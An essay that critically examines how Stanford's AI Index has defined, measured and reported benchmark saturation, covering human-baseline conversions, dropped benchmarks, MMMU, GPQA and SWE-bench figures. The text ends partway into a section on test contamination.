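# How Stanford's AI Index has reported and interpreted benchmark saturation

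## What the AI Index is and how it measures AI performance

The AI Index is an annual report on artificial intelligence from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its staff compile data on research, investment, jobs, education, law and public opinion, and one chapter tracks how well AI systems do on standard tests, called benchmarks. Since 2021, the editions have recorded AI systems reaching the top of one benchmark after another or surpassing human scores, and the editors have kept adding harder benchmarks. When every leading system passes a test, AI may have become very good at something, or the test may have stopped measuring anything. How well the staff can tell which has happened depends on where the scores come from and how they convert them.

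### Origin and readers

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts roughly every five years to reassess the state of AI and is planned to run for at least a century. AI100 launched in December 2014 and published its first study in September 2016 (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). The Index began afterwards to complement these large studies with yearly reports in between, the first of which appeared in December 2017.

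Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the Index and assembled its first steering committee. He said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI, and he wanted a "fact-based measuring stick" for progress. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* separated two kinds of figures. "How much" figures counted activity, such as conference attendance and venture investment. "How good" figures, which include benchmark scores, measured technical performance, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems.

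The first two editions came out in December, but the fourth came out in March 2021 and the ninth in April 2026. A recent edition therefore mostly describes the year before the one in its title.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists governments, research institutions and companies among its users. That is the publisher's own account, but the press does quote the report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page lists mentions in Forbes and The Hill within days of the 2026 release. The 2026 edition is 423 pages long, according to SRI (2026), the research institute where the committee's co-chair Raymond Perrault works. Many readers presumably read only the takeaways at the front, so how a result is summarized there matters almost as much as the result itself.

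HAI calls the Index independent, and its introduction to the 2026 edition warns that much of the data about AI comes from organizations with a stake in AI's success. Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google sit on the steering committee, and both companies build models that the Index ranks. Nothing in the reports suggests that this has affected any figures, but it is relevant to the Index's rule on company-reported scores.

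### Benchmarks and the three conditions called saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), created in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and sciences. A law question might describe a contract dispute and offer four possible rulings. The model picks one, and its score is the share of its picks that match the answer key, so guessing earns about 25%. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives scores of 27.9% for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and 92.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The human baseline, which is the score of a particular group of people used as the reference for "human level", is 89.8%.

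Because the questions stay the same, scores from 2019 and 2024 are comparable. But no model can score above 100%, so a fixed test eventually stops showing progress. HAI was aware of this limit early on. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) states that most measures of technical performance show the best system at each date on a fixed benchmark, and that the staff tried metrics that let the benchmark change over time for two problems in symbolic reasoning. The main performance chart of the 2025 and 2026 editions still uses fixed tests.

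When people call a benchmark saturated, they may mean any of these:

- **Scores near the maximum.** Little room is left for a better model to show that it is better. On MMLU, o1-preview left 7.7 percentage points.
- **Scores above the human baseline.** The best model does better than the reference group of people.
- **Leading models too close to tell apart.** The differences at the top are no larger than the noise in the measurement.

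MMLU comes close to meeting all of these criteria at once, which is perhaps why "saturation" is so easily used for any of them. Other tests meet some criteria but not others. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about very long documents, human experts working under a 15-minute limit scored 53.7%. The best model scored 57.7%, which is above the human baseline but still means it got more than four in ten questions wrong. On the coding test BigCodeBench, the human standard is 97%, so a model that scored 95% would be near the maximum but still below people. In the 2026 edition's tests of tax, mortgage, corporate finance and legal work, scores range from 60% to 90%, yet as little as 3 percentage points separate the top 15 models on a single test, which shows that models can have similar scores well below the maximum.

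In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI defines a benchmark as saturated once models score "so high that a test can no longer distinguish between them". The definition requires both high scores and top models that the test can't tell apart, but it doesn't include a human baseline. This is sensible because benchmarks are meant to compare models, and a test can still rank them long after the best one has outscored some group of people.

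HAI does not always follow its own definition of saturation. In the first highlight of the same chapter, it cites a 30-point gain within a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and then describes evaluations as "saturated in months". The top score on that exam in the 2025 edition was 8.8%. A 30-point gain from there would still leave about 60% of the questions unsolved, so the example shows rapid progress but not saturation as HAI defines it. HAI had already used inconsistent criteria in the 2021 edition. It called for harder vision benchmarks because scores were flattening, but argued that language systems had advanced beyond their tests because they reached human level on SuperGLUE, a suite of English-language tasks.

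Top scores can be close either because the test fails to separate the models or because the models are similarly capable. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with over 12,000 questions and ten answer options, shows both possibilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 percentage point apart on the original MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a real difference that the older test had failed to show. By early 2026, top scores on MMLU-Pro were also close, with the top 15 models between 87.0% and 91.2%, and ten of them between 87.0% and 87.8%. Rewording the prompt alone can move an MMLU-Pro score by an estimated 2 points, so the order of those ten means very little, although the leader is probably better than the fifteenth.

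HAI reads this crowding as a sign of how competitive the field has become, and there is some independent support for that. On the Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, models receive ratings modelled on those of chess players. Such ratings have no maximum. In March 2026 the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI nevertheless stood within 22 points of each other, and on the standard chess formula a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. A ceiling on the score cannot explain that. (Easy prompts might, since two models of different ability can both answer them well.)

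### Where the scores come from

The AI Index team mostly gathers benchmark scores that others have produced, drawing on public leaderboards, repositories that collect results from research papers, and companies' papers, blog posts and product releases. HAI says in both the 2025 and 2026 editions that it assumes company-reported results are accurate.

The rule is understandable, because a company's announcement is often the first place a new model's scores appear, and checking them all would be a large project. But a company can choose how to prompt its model and which results to publish. HAI notes in the 2025 edition that developers' MMLU scores sometimes differ by as much as five percentage points from those that academic researchers later measured. The claim that AI has passed people on MMLU rests on the best model's 2.5-point lead over the human baseline, which is half the size of that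 discrepancy. Contamination, where test questions turn up in a model's training data, is a separate problem that can affect even honestly reported scores.

The team also freezes its data early in the year of publication. The benchmark scores in the 2025 edition are current as of mid-February 2025, but according to a footnote, the data in the chart comparing AI with human performance, and in other sections, is from early January. The stated date for the 2026 edition is "early 2026", and its Arena ratings were exported in March. A reader in December 2026 sees scores that are at least nine months old, on tests where the leading score can rise by 30 points in a year.

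### The chart of AI against human performance

The chart that sums up the performance chapter puts very different tests on one scale. The AI Index team picks one benchmark to stand for each kind of task: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, stands for image classification, and MMLU for language understanding across many subjects. For each benchmark and each year they take the best score that any model achieved and divide it by the human baseline:

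percent of human baseline = 100 × (best AI score of the year ÷ human baseline)

If people score 80% on a test and the year's best model scores 84%, the chart shows 105%, because 84 ÷ 80 = 1.05. HAI explains such a value as a model performing 5% better than the human baseline. The model leads by 4 percentage points and still fails 16 of every 100 tasks.

The 2025 chart has eight lines and the 2026 chart has eleven, with data from 2012 onwards. Each point shows the result of the model that did best on that benchmark that year, so the lines together do not describe any single system. One benchmark is also a small sample of each task. HAI cautions that the chart covers only tasks that allow structured scoring and may miss abilities that matter in real use.

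The conversion has an obvious attraction, since raw scores on a photograph test and a mathematics test mean little side by side. It also throws away the number of tasks that remain unsolved. An invented test on which people score 40 and the best model 42 comes out at 105% as well, with 58 tasks in 100 still beyond the model. Real benchmarks show the same effect. LongBench v2 is not in HAI's chart, but the same formula applies to it:

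| Benchmark | Best AI score | Human baseline | Percent of human baseline | Share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 84% | 80% | 105.0% | 16% |
| MMLU, 2025 edition | 92.3% | 89.8% | 102.8% | 7.7% |
| LongBench v2, 2026 edition | 57.7% | 53.7% | 107.4% | 42.3% |

LongBench v2 has the highest value in the table but also by far the most left to solve. The maximum possible value also differs between lines. A perfect score would appear as 111% on MMLU but as 103% on a test where people score 97%. A line that levels off just above 100% may therefore have reached its maximum or may have plenty of room left, and the chart doesn't show which.

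The percentage also doesn't show who the humans were or what conditions they worked under. If the people who scored 80 in the invented example were students, and specialists would have scored 96, comparing the same model with the specialists would lower its result from 105% to 87.5%. The time allowed also matters. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks that the 2025 edition covers, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the systems when both had 32 hours. The formula would give 400% for the first result and 50% for the second.

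The wording around the chart can also mislead. In its list of takeaways for 2026, HAI says that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 60% to near 100% "of meeting the human baseline". The sentence in the chapter reads "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that models now solve nearly every task. The timeline of model releases two pages earlier gives lower raw scores of about 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 77% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

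## Shrinking yearly gains on older benchmarks, 2021 to 2024

The editions of 2021 to 2024 follow many benchmarks over several years, so a reader can see how much the best score rose each year. On many older tests the rises were small by 2022, and HAI took this as a sign that the tests were nearly used up. These are the best scores in three editions on five well-known tests:

| Benchmark | Human baseline | 2021 edition | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
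|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (label a photograph, one guess) | none given | 90.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| SuperGLUE (English tasks) | 89.8 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 91.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text) | 89.5 | 93.0 | 93.2 | left out |
| VQA (questions about an image) | 80.8 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 84.3 |
| VCR (answer a question about an image and pick the reason) | 85.0 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 75.6 |

The first three rows barely change. The last two change more, although part of the final jump on VQA may be because the staff switched from the results of an annual competition in 2022 to scores from research papers in 2023.

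### 2021 and 2022: language systems pass the human baselines

Stanford HAI titled one highlight of the 2021 edition "Natural Language Processing (NLP) outruns its evaluation metrics". The main example was GLUE, a set of English tasks from 2018. Systems did so well on it that researchers released SuperGLUE, with harder and more varied tasks, in May 2019. Less than two years later, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, half a point above the human baseline, and HAI suggested that SuperGLUE might need replacing too. A SuperGLUE score is an average over several tasks, so a model can lead overall and still do worse than people on some of them, as HAI points out.

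SQuAD followed the same pattern. Systems took 25 months to pass the human score on the first version, which asks questions about Wikipedia articles. The second version added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't, and systems passed the human score on it in 10 months. This is the clearest evidence in the early editions that benchmarks were saturating faster. However, it comes from only one pair of tests, and researchers had already refined their methods on the first before they tried the second.

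According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, AI systems outperformed people on SuperGLUE and SQuAD by 1% to 5%, and yearly gains on the two versions of SQuAD had shrunk to 0.4% and 0.2%. People still did better on aNLI, a test of choosing the most plausible explanation for an event, but their lead had fallen from 9 percentage points in 2019 to 1. HAI concluded that AI had not yet mastered complex language tasks. The following year, the best system passed people on aNLI, scoring 93.7% against their 92.9%.

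The 2022 edition found that on 9 of 10 benchmarks, the best system had trained on extra data, meaning material from outside the benchmark's own training set, such as Instagram photographs for ImageNet. HAI noted that the trend favors companies with access to huge datasets. It also means that higher scores in any of these series may come from more data rather than a better method. On ImageNet, the best system with extra data scored 90.9% and the best without it 87.8%. In the next edition, the top score with extra data was only 0.1 percentage points higher, while the top score without it had risen 0.7 points to 88.5%.

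### 2023: the "Benchmark Saturation" highlight

The second of the ten main takeaways in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* is that yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal" and that benchmarks are reaching saturation faster. ImageNet, at 91.0%, is a typical case of marginal improvement.

The evidence is in a one-page highlight called "Benchmark Saturation". For each of 23 benchmarks, the staff calculated two percentage changes:

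improvement in the last year = 100 × (best score now − best score a year ago) ÷ best score a year ago

improvement since launch = 100 × (best score now − first best score) ÷ first best score

The best ImageNet score rose from about 63.3% to 91.0% in a decade, a relative improvement of about 44%, compared with 0.1% in the last year. Across the 23 benchmarks, the median improvement was 42.4% since launch and 4% in the last year. Scores on 16 of them improved by less than 5% that year.

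The contrast between 42.4% and 4% looks dramatic, but the larger figure covers several years and the smaller one only one. Most of the score series in the chapter begin between 2014 and 2019. If a score grows by 42.4% over five years at a steady rate, it grows by about 7.3% a year. A fall from roughly 7% to 4% is probably a better description of the slowdown, which makes it real but much less steep. (The medians hide the individual histories, so this is only a rough check.)

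The largest possible percentage gain also shrinks as scores approach 100%. A system at 50% can double its score, while a system at 90% can raise its score by at most 11%. Errors can still fall a lot. On VoxCeleb, a test of recognizing who is speaking, the error rate went from about 0.42% to 0.14% in 2022. That eliminated two thirds of the errors, which would matter for a voice lock, but it increased accuracy by less than 0.3%.

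The claim about speed has weaker support. The highlight doesn't measure how long benchmarks take to saturate, and the individual cases are mixed. Systems passed people on two benchmarks released in 2019, SuperGLUE in under two years and aNLI in about three. On VCR, released in 2018, they were still almost 10 points behind in 2022. Nestor Maslej, the Index's editor-in-chief, later said in a Nature article, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, that a decade ago benchmarks "would serve the community for 5–10 years" and that they now often become irrelevant in just a few. He is well placed to judge, but the 2023 edition's figures don't establish that benchmarks are saturating faster.

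A comparison elsewhere in the chapter gives good reason to doubt that AI itself was slowing down. The AI Index staff gave three OpenAI models the same prompt, about Theodore Roosevelt's achievements as president. GPT-2, from 2019, produced mostly gibberish. GPT-3, from 2020, credited him with leading the country out of the Great Depression, which Franklin Roosevelt did. ChatGPT, from late 2022, got all but one of its facts right. One prompt is limited evidence, but the improvement from GPT-3 to ChatGPT looks large, while the best SuperGLUE score rose by only one point between the 2021 and 2023 editions.

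### Parli's argument about reliability

Vanessa Parli, associate director of research programs at HAI and a member of the steering committee, said in Stanford HAI's interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that the team had analyzed about 50 benchmarks and published over 20. She said progress on most was minimal, "to the point we decided not to include some in the report".

If the team left out tests because they had stalled, the median gain across all 50 was probably lower than the 4% given in the highlight. The 2023 edition also omits both versions of SQuAD, because nobody had posted a new top score.

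Parli thought most benchmarks had reached a point, at 80–90% accuracy, "where we cannot do much better". This is doubtful as a general rule, because a test with sound questions can still distinguish between systems that score well above that range. Scores on ImageNet, her own example, went on to rise 1.54% in 2023, about 15 times the previous year's gain.

Her other argument is stronger. She said ChatGPT did quite well on some benchmarks but gave wrong or unwanted answers and was hard to interact with, so high scores had not made it reliable. She wanted benchmarks to also cover bias, toxicity and the trade-offs between reducing them and improving accuracy, and pointed to HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models on several of these at once.

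This complaint is different from saturation. A harder version of SuperGLUE would separate the best models again, but it wouldn't measure how often they make things up or mislead their users. If Parli is right, replacing old tests with harder ones of the same kind solves only part of the problem.

### 2024: human comparisons and dropped benchmarks

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* says in summary that "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all." AI was ahead on several benchmarks, including some in image classification, visual reasoning and English understanding, but behind on competition-level mathematics, visual commonsense reasoning (the VCR test) and planning.

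Nature turned this into a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in her newsletter post *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that beating people on benchmarks does not show that AI beats them at the tasks themselves. Researchers name a dataset after a general ability, such as "reading comprehension", because they hope it tests that ability, but it does not always do so. Her objection also applies to HAI's chapter, which describes AI as surpassing "human capabilities across a range of tasks" and uses one benchmark to represent each task.

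The dates when AI passed people are also less certain than they look. In the 2024 edition, HAI says AI passed people on VQA in 2020, but the 2022 edition shows the best system still a point below people at the end of 2021. For aNLI, the 2024 edition gives 2021 and the 2023 edition gives 2022. The staff's dating rule may be partly responsible. According to the 2023 edition's appendix, for many benchmarks they used the year a paper first appeared but the score from its latest version. A result that researchers added to a 2021 paper in 2022 could therefore count for 2021, which would also shift some of the yearly gains.

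The same chapter lists 15 benchmarks that HAI dropped because of saturation:

- **Images and video:** ImageNet, VQA, Cityscapes (street scenes), Kvasir-SEG (polyps in medical images), MPII (body positions), STL-10 (image generation) and three versions of Kinetics (activities in video clips).
- **Language:** SuperGLUE, aNLI, SST-5 (sentiment in film reviews), and arXiv and PubMed (summaries of scientific papers).
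- **Speech:** VoxCeleb.

A footnote adds four more, bringing the total to 19 of the 23 benchmarks in the 2023 highlight. HAI replaced them with 18 others, including MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench. Thirteen of the 18 were new in 2023.

Dropping old tests makes sense in a report meant to compare current systems, but it makes the remaining scores a less reliable measure of the speed of progress. Suppose an edition has ten benchmarks, and scores rise by 1% on eight old ones and by 20% on two recent ones. The median gain is 1%. If the editors replace the eight old tests with new ones on which scores also rise by 20%, the median gain becomes 20%, though no model has improved. This is a selection effect, because the editors chose which tests to keep partly by how fast their scores were rising.

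The effect appears to be large in HAI's own data. Scores on most benchmarks rise quickly soon after launch and then more slowly. A set that the editors keep refreshing therefore always contains many tests in their fastest phase, while the gains on a fixed set shrink with age even if models improve as quickly as before. So neither the small gains of 2023 nor the larger ones on the new tests directly measure how fast AI is improving. Comparing tests at the same age would be fairer, for example by their gains in the second year after launch. The new tests age as well. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

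### What a flat score can mean

A score may stop rising because systems have solved the task, because wrong labels make a higher score impossible, or because researchers have stopped trying to improve it. HAI wrote in 2024 that stagnation indicates either a plateau in AI capabilities or a shift among researchers toward harder problems. It added in a footnote that scores can also stay flat because a problem is hard, but that it mostly uses "saturation" to mean near-perfect results.

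The scores alone distinguish some of these cases. The best result on ImageNet is 99.0% when a system may make five guesses per photograph, and HAI reasonably observed in 2022 that this left little room for improvement. The best SST-5 score in the 2023 edition was only 59.8%, yet a year later HAI listed the test among those dropped for saturation. By HAI's own footnote, SST-5 doesn't belong on that list unless human readers disagree so much about a sentence's sentiment that 60% is close to the best possible score.

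A slow year can be misleading. The best score on VCR rose by only 1.5 percentage points between the 2021 and 2022 editions, and HAI suggested that significant progress might require new techniques, but the score then rose by 3.6 points.

Even a score near 100% shows only that systems can handle the examples in that benchmark, not that they have solved the task in general. Systems did very well on the original ImageNet photographs, but the 2021 edition describes ImageNet Adversarial, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers persistently get wrong, such as a butterfly on a carpet with a similar texture.

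Wrong labels are much harder to detect from a score series. If 6 in 100 labels on a test were wrong, a perfect system would score about 94%, so a system at 91% could gain only about 3 more points, rather than the 9 it could gain if every label were right. On ImageNet, the best systems reach about 91% with one guess and 99% with five. In the roughly 8% of cases where the label is among the five guesses but isn't the first, the system may have made a mistake, or the photograph may show two objects and the label may name the other one. HAI does not mention faulty labels among its reasons for flat scores in 2024, and its yearly figures cannot be used to distinguish them from real errors.

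Loss of interest should be easier to check, by counting the papers that use a benchmark. HAI counted them for Kvasir-SEG in the 2022 edition and found 6 in 2020 and 25 in 2021. The 2024 list of dropped tests has no such counts. HAI marked 12 of the 15 "NA", meaning no improvement, which for any of them could mean that dozens of teams failed to beat the record or that nobody tried.

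## Large gains on harder benchmarks: MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench

Scores on the benchmarks that HAI added in 2024 rose much faster than scores on the ones it had dropped. The first highlight in the performance chapter of the 2025 edition is "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever", and Stanford HAI supports it with three tests that researchers introduced in 2023:

| Benchmark | Best score, 2023 | Best score, 2024 | Gain in percentage points | Human baseline |
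|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% | 18.8 | 82.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% | 48.9 | 81.2% |
| SWE-bench | 4.4% | 71.7% | 67.3 | none given |

These are very large gains for a single year, but "masters" fits only GPQA, the only one of the three tests on which a model beat the human baseline. "Faster than ever" is also doubtful if it refers to how long AI takes to catch up with people. OpenAI's o3 outscored the human experts on GPQA about 13 months after the test came out, while earlier systems had outscored people on SQuAD 2.0 in 10 months.

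### What the three tests ask

MMMU has about 11,500 college-level questions in six fields, including business, medicine and engineering. The questions come with charts, maps, tables or chemical structures, so a model might have to read a limit off a table and use it in a word problem. The score is the share of correct answers. According to the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI reports scores on the validation set, as MMMU's creators recommend. MMMU also has a larger, harder test set, whose answers its creators have not released.

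GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them to be hard to answer with a web search. One sample question in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* asks which of four energy differences would let someone clearly distinguish two energy levels. Developers mostly use the 198-question "Diamond" subset, on which guessing scores about 25%.

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and must write a patch that fixes it. This often means changing several functions that depend on each other. The score is the share of problems solved. The Lite subset is cheaper to run, and the Verified subset contains problems that people have checked.

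### Checking the starting figures

The starting score for MMMU matches the 2024 edition, which gives 59.4% for Google's Gemini Ultra. The other two don't match.

In the 2025 edition, HAI says that the 2024 report gave GPT-4 a score of 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, but its GPQA section gives 41.0%, for GPT-4 with web search on the main set of questions. The difference hardly matters when the gain is almost 50 points.

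The best SWE-bench score in the 2024 edition is 4.8%, not 4.4%. Anthropic's Claude 2 achieved it on the full set of problems, after the researchers told it which files the real programmers had changed. When a search program chose the files instead, Claude 2 solved only 1.96%. HAI doesn't say in the 2025 edition which set the 4.4% comes from, but it does say that its charts report Verified scores, so the figure is probably an older model's result on that subset. If so, both scores behind the 67-point gain at least come from the same problems.

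The SWE-bench scores being compared almost certainly don't come from the same kind of scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps. Many of the entries in the 2025 chart are agents, such as Amazon Q Developer Agent, which can search the code and revise their work. Some of the gain therefore comes from the scaffolds rather than the models.

HAI's charts for the Lite subset give a rough idea of how much scaffolds and models each contributed. In the 2025 edition, four scaffolds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 40.7% and 44.7%, a range of 4 points. In the 2026 edition, the KGCompass scaffold scored 46.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58.3% with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, a gain of about 12 points. This suggests that better models contributed more, but all of these scaffolds are fairly sophisticated, and Claude 2 might have gained much more than 4 points from any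 of them.

There is other evidence that the models really improved in 2024. The top scores on all three tests came from o1 and o3, OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. o3 also did well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a new rule. The record had risen only from 20% to 33% in four years before o3 scored 75.7% on a private set of puzzles, a result that memorized answers are unlikely to explain.

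According to the 2025 edition, however, o1 was also nearly six times as expensive as GPT-4o and 30 times slower. A chart of each year's best score therefore reflects both better models and the use of more computation per answer.

### How the choice of experts changes the result

MMMU has more than one human baseline. HAI compared the best model with a "medium" expert in 2024 and 2025, who scored 82.6%. In the MMMU section of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI uses the best expert instead, who scored 88.6%. The formula for percent of human baseline gives quite different results for the two:

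| Edition | Best AI score | Percent of medium expert | Percent of best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 59.4% | 71.9% | 67.0% |
| 2025 | 78.2% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 2026 | 88.2% | 106.8% | 99.5% |

By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had either clearly overtaken human experts or not quite caught up with them, depending on whether it was compared with the medium expert or the best one. Both baselines are reasonable. The medium expert is a better guide to whether a model could do an ordinary specialist's work, while the best expert is a better guide to whether it has exceeded what people can do. But switching from the medium expert to the best one between editions hides when AI passed the medium expert.

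The 2026 wording is also inconsistent. The chapter says that models have "reached or approached" the human level on several reasoning tests, including MMMU, which is accurate for a score 0.4 points below the best expert's. But in the report's first takeaway, Stanford HAI says that several models "meet or exceed human baselines" on multimodal reasoning, the task MMMU represents. This is true only if the baseline is the medium expert's score.

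The experts' score on GPQA depends on which questions they answered. The 2024 edition gives 65% for PhD-level experts in its text and 72.5% for expert validators in its chart of the main set. For the Diamond subset, the 2025 edition gives 81.3% in its text and 81.2% in its chart. The UK AI Security Institute uses a lower baseline of 69.7% for the same subset, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65%. The benchmark catalogue LabIndex lists 65% for experts in their own field, 74% after discounting clear mistakes, and 81.3% on Diamond.

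Experts do better on Diamond than on the main set, even though HAI calls Diamond the most challenging part of the test. Selection probably explains this. If the creators chose questions partly because the experts had agreed on the right answers, those experts were bound to score well on them. A new group of experts would then probably score lower than 81%.

This makes HAI's baseline hard for AI to beat. o3's score of 87.7% is 108% of the 81.2% baseline but 126% of the 69.7% baseline. AI has therefore passed experts on these questions by any of the published figures, but the size of its lead depends on which figure is used.

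### "60% to near 100%" on SWE-bench Verified

In the first takeaway of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI gives SWE-bench results of 60% for 2024 and "near 100%" for 2025 as percentages of a human score, not of problems solved. HAI doesn't give the human score in the chart or in its section on SWE-bench, so readers have to infer it.

The best score in that section is 76.8%, from Claude 4.5 Opus. If "near 100%" means anything from 96% to 100%, the human baseline must lie between 76.8% and 80%:

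76.8 ÷ 1.00 = 76.8 and 76.8 ÷ 0.96 = 80

A value of 60% for 2024 would then correspond to a raw score of about 46% to 48%. Yet in the previous edition, HAI gave 71.7% as the best score of 2024. On the same baseline, that would be 90% to 93%, and the rise over the year would be 6 or 7 points, not 40.

A change of scaffold may explain this. The Verified results in the 2026 edition's SWE-bench chart all use the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models. OpenAI's score for o3 came from a different setup. If HAI also used a simple, common scaffold for the 2024 point in its summary chart, a raw score below 50% would be plausible, and the comparison with 2025 would be fairer. But HAI should have explained why the best 2024 score is so much lower than in the previous edition, especially since the figure is in its first takeaway.

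Going by the scores in the two SWE-bench sections, the best result rose only from 71.7% to 76.8%, leaving almost a quarter of the problems unsolved. Known flaws in SWE-bench Verified may account for some of these failures.

### Do the scores show that progress is accelerating?

The same takeaway begins, "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating". A large gain in one year is good evidence against a plateau. Acceleration is a stronger claim because it requires the latest gain to be larger than the previous one, measured on a scale where gains are comparable.

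Percentage points are a poor scale for this. Going from 2% to 12% may take as much improvement as going from 50% to 88%. One alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the solved and unsolved shares:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0. As an invented illustration, suppose that a model's ability on some test rises by exactly 2 log-odds units every year:

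| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 10 |

Someone who followed only the scores would report slow progress, then a breakthrough, then saturation, even though the pace never changed.

Converting HAI's own scores to log-odds gives these gains:

| Benchmark | From the 2023 score to the 2024 score | From the 2024 score to the 2026 edition |
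|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.42 | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench | 4.01 | 0.27 |

The later gain is smaller on all three tests, but this doesn't show that AI progress slowed in 2025. Faulty questions hold scores down near the top of a test, and HAI changed its sources for all three benchmarks between the editions. The SWE-bench figure is especially uncertain because the 2024 score may have been about 47%, as the summary chart implies, which would make the later gain 1.3 log-odds units rather than 0.27. Log-odds are also only one possible scale, and they don't correct for guessing.

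AI progress may well have been accelerating, but scores on newer tests don't establish that either. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers tasks such as compiling code and setting up servers, the best score rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026. That is a gain of 2.6 units, slightly more than on GPQA in 2024 but less than on SWE-bench.

### The next replacements

GPQA has since become saturated, like the tests it replaced. HAI's 2026 edition gives a top score of 93%, which agrees with the 92.9% that the UK AI Security Institute measured for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. By June 2026, the best score was 94.1%, according to LabIndex. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects published results, ranks a Gemini 4 model first, at 96.4%, from a test Epoch AI ran in October 2026.

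Diamond has only 198 questions, so these percentages correspond to few mistakes. o3 got about 24 questions wrong in 2024, the best model in the 2026 edition about 14, and the Gemini 4 model about 7. Halving the number of mistakes is a real improvement, but the test can barely measure it. The UK institute's result for Gemini 3 Pro had a standard error (a measure of how much a score might vary by chance) of 1.8 points, or between 3 and 4 questions.

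Humanity's Last Exam was one of the successors HAI introduced in 2025. Experts contributed its multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which cover dozens of academic subjects. HAI counts 2,700 questions in both its 2025 and 2026 editions, while Artificial Analysis counts 2,500. The best score rose from 8.8%, set by o1, in the earlier edition to 38.3% in the later one. HAI gives no human baseline.

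The starting score was low partly because the creators tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model could answer it. Suppose two models can each answer 10% of a large pool of questions, but not the same ones. If the creators remove every question the first model gets right, it scores 0% on the rest, while the second could still score close to 10% without being any better. Some of the early rise on such a test is therefore to be expected from any new model, but a rise to 38.3% is probably too large for this to be the main cause. That score was still below the 50% that the creators speculated models could exceed by the end of 2025.

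Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster, within a single edition. Epoch AI built the benchmark from hundreds of original mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days to solve. The best of the six models it tested solved 2%. In the 2025 highlights, HAI says AI systems solve only 2% of the problems. But the FrontierMath section of the same chapter adds a reported score of 25.2% for o3, so the highlight was already out of date when HAI published it.

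The 2026 edition follows only Tier 4, the hardest group of FrontierMath problems, on which the best score rose from near 0% in 2024 to 31.3% at the end of 2025. Because these problems are harder than those behind the 25.2% score in the earlier edition, the 6-point difference between the two scores understates how much AI improved.

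## Contamination, faulty questions and unreliable scores

The early editions of the AI Index contain scattered warnings about benchmarks, such as those about SuperGLUE averages and extra training data, and Vanessa Parli made her complaint about reliability in an interview. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI covered such problems in a three-page subsection called "Benchmarking AI", but did not question the reliability of scores in any of the chapter's ten highlights. A year later, Stanford HAI used one of the eleven highlights to warn of "growing reliability and gaming concerns, with error rates up to 42%".

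A flaw could explain the gains of recent years only if it were large and growing. The best GPQA score rose from 39% to 88% in a single year, which is too much for a small flaw to explain. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, they were wrong last year too, so they don't explain why a score has doubled since then.

### Contamination and the GSM1k study

People post and discuss test questions online, so contamination can grow as new models train on newer copies of the web. Stanford HAI wrote in 2025 that a study by Scale, which supplies data to AI developers, had found "significant contamination" in many language models on GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems.

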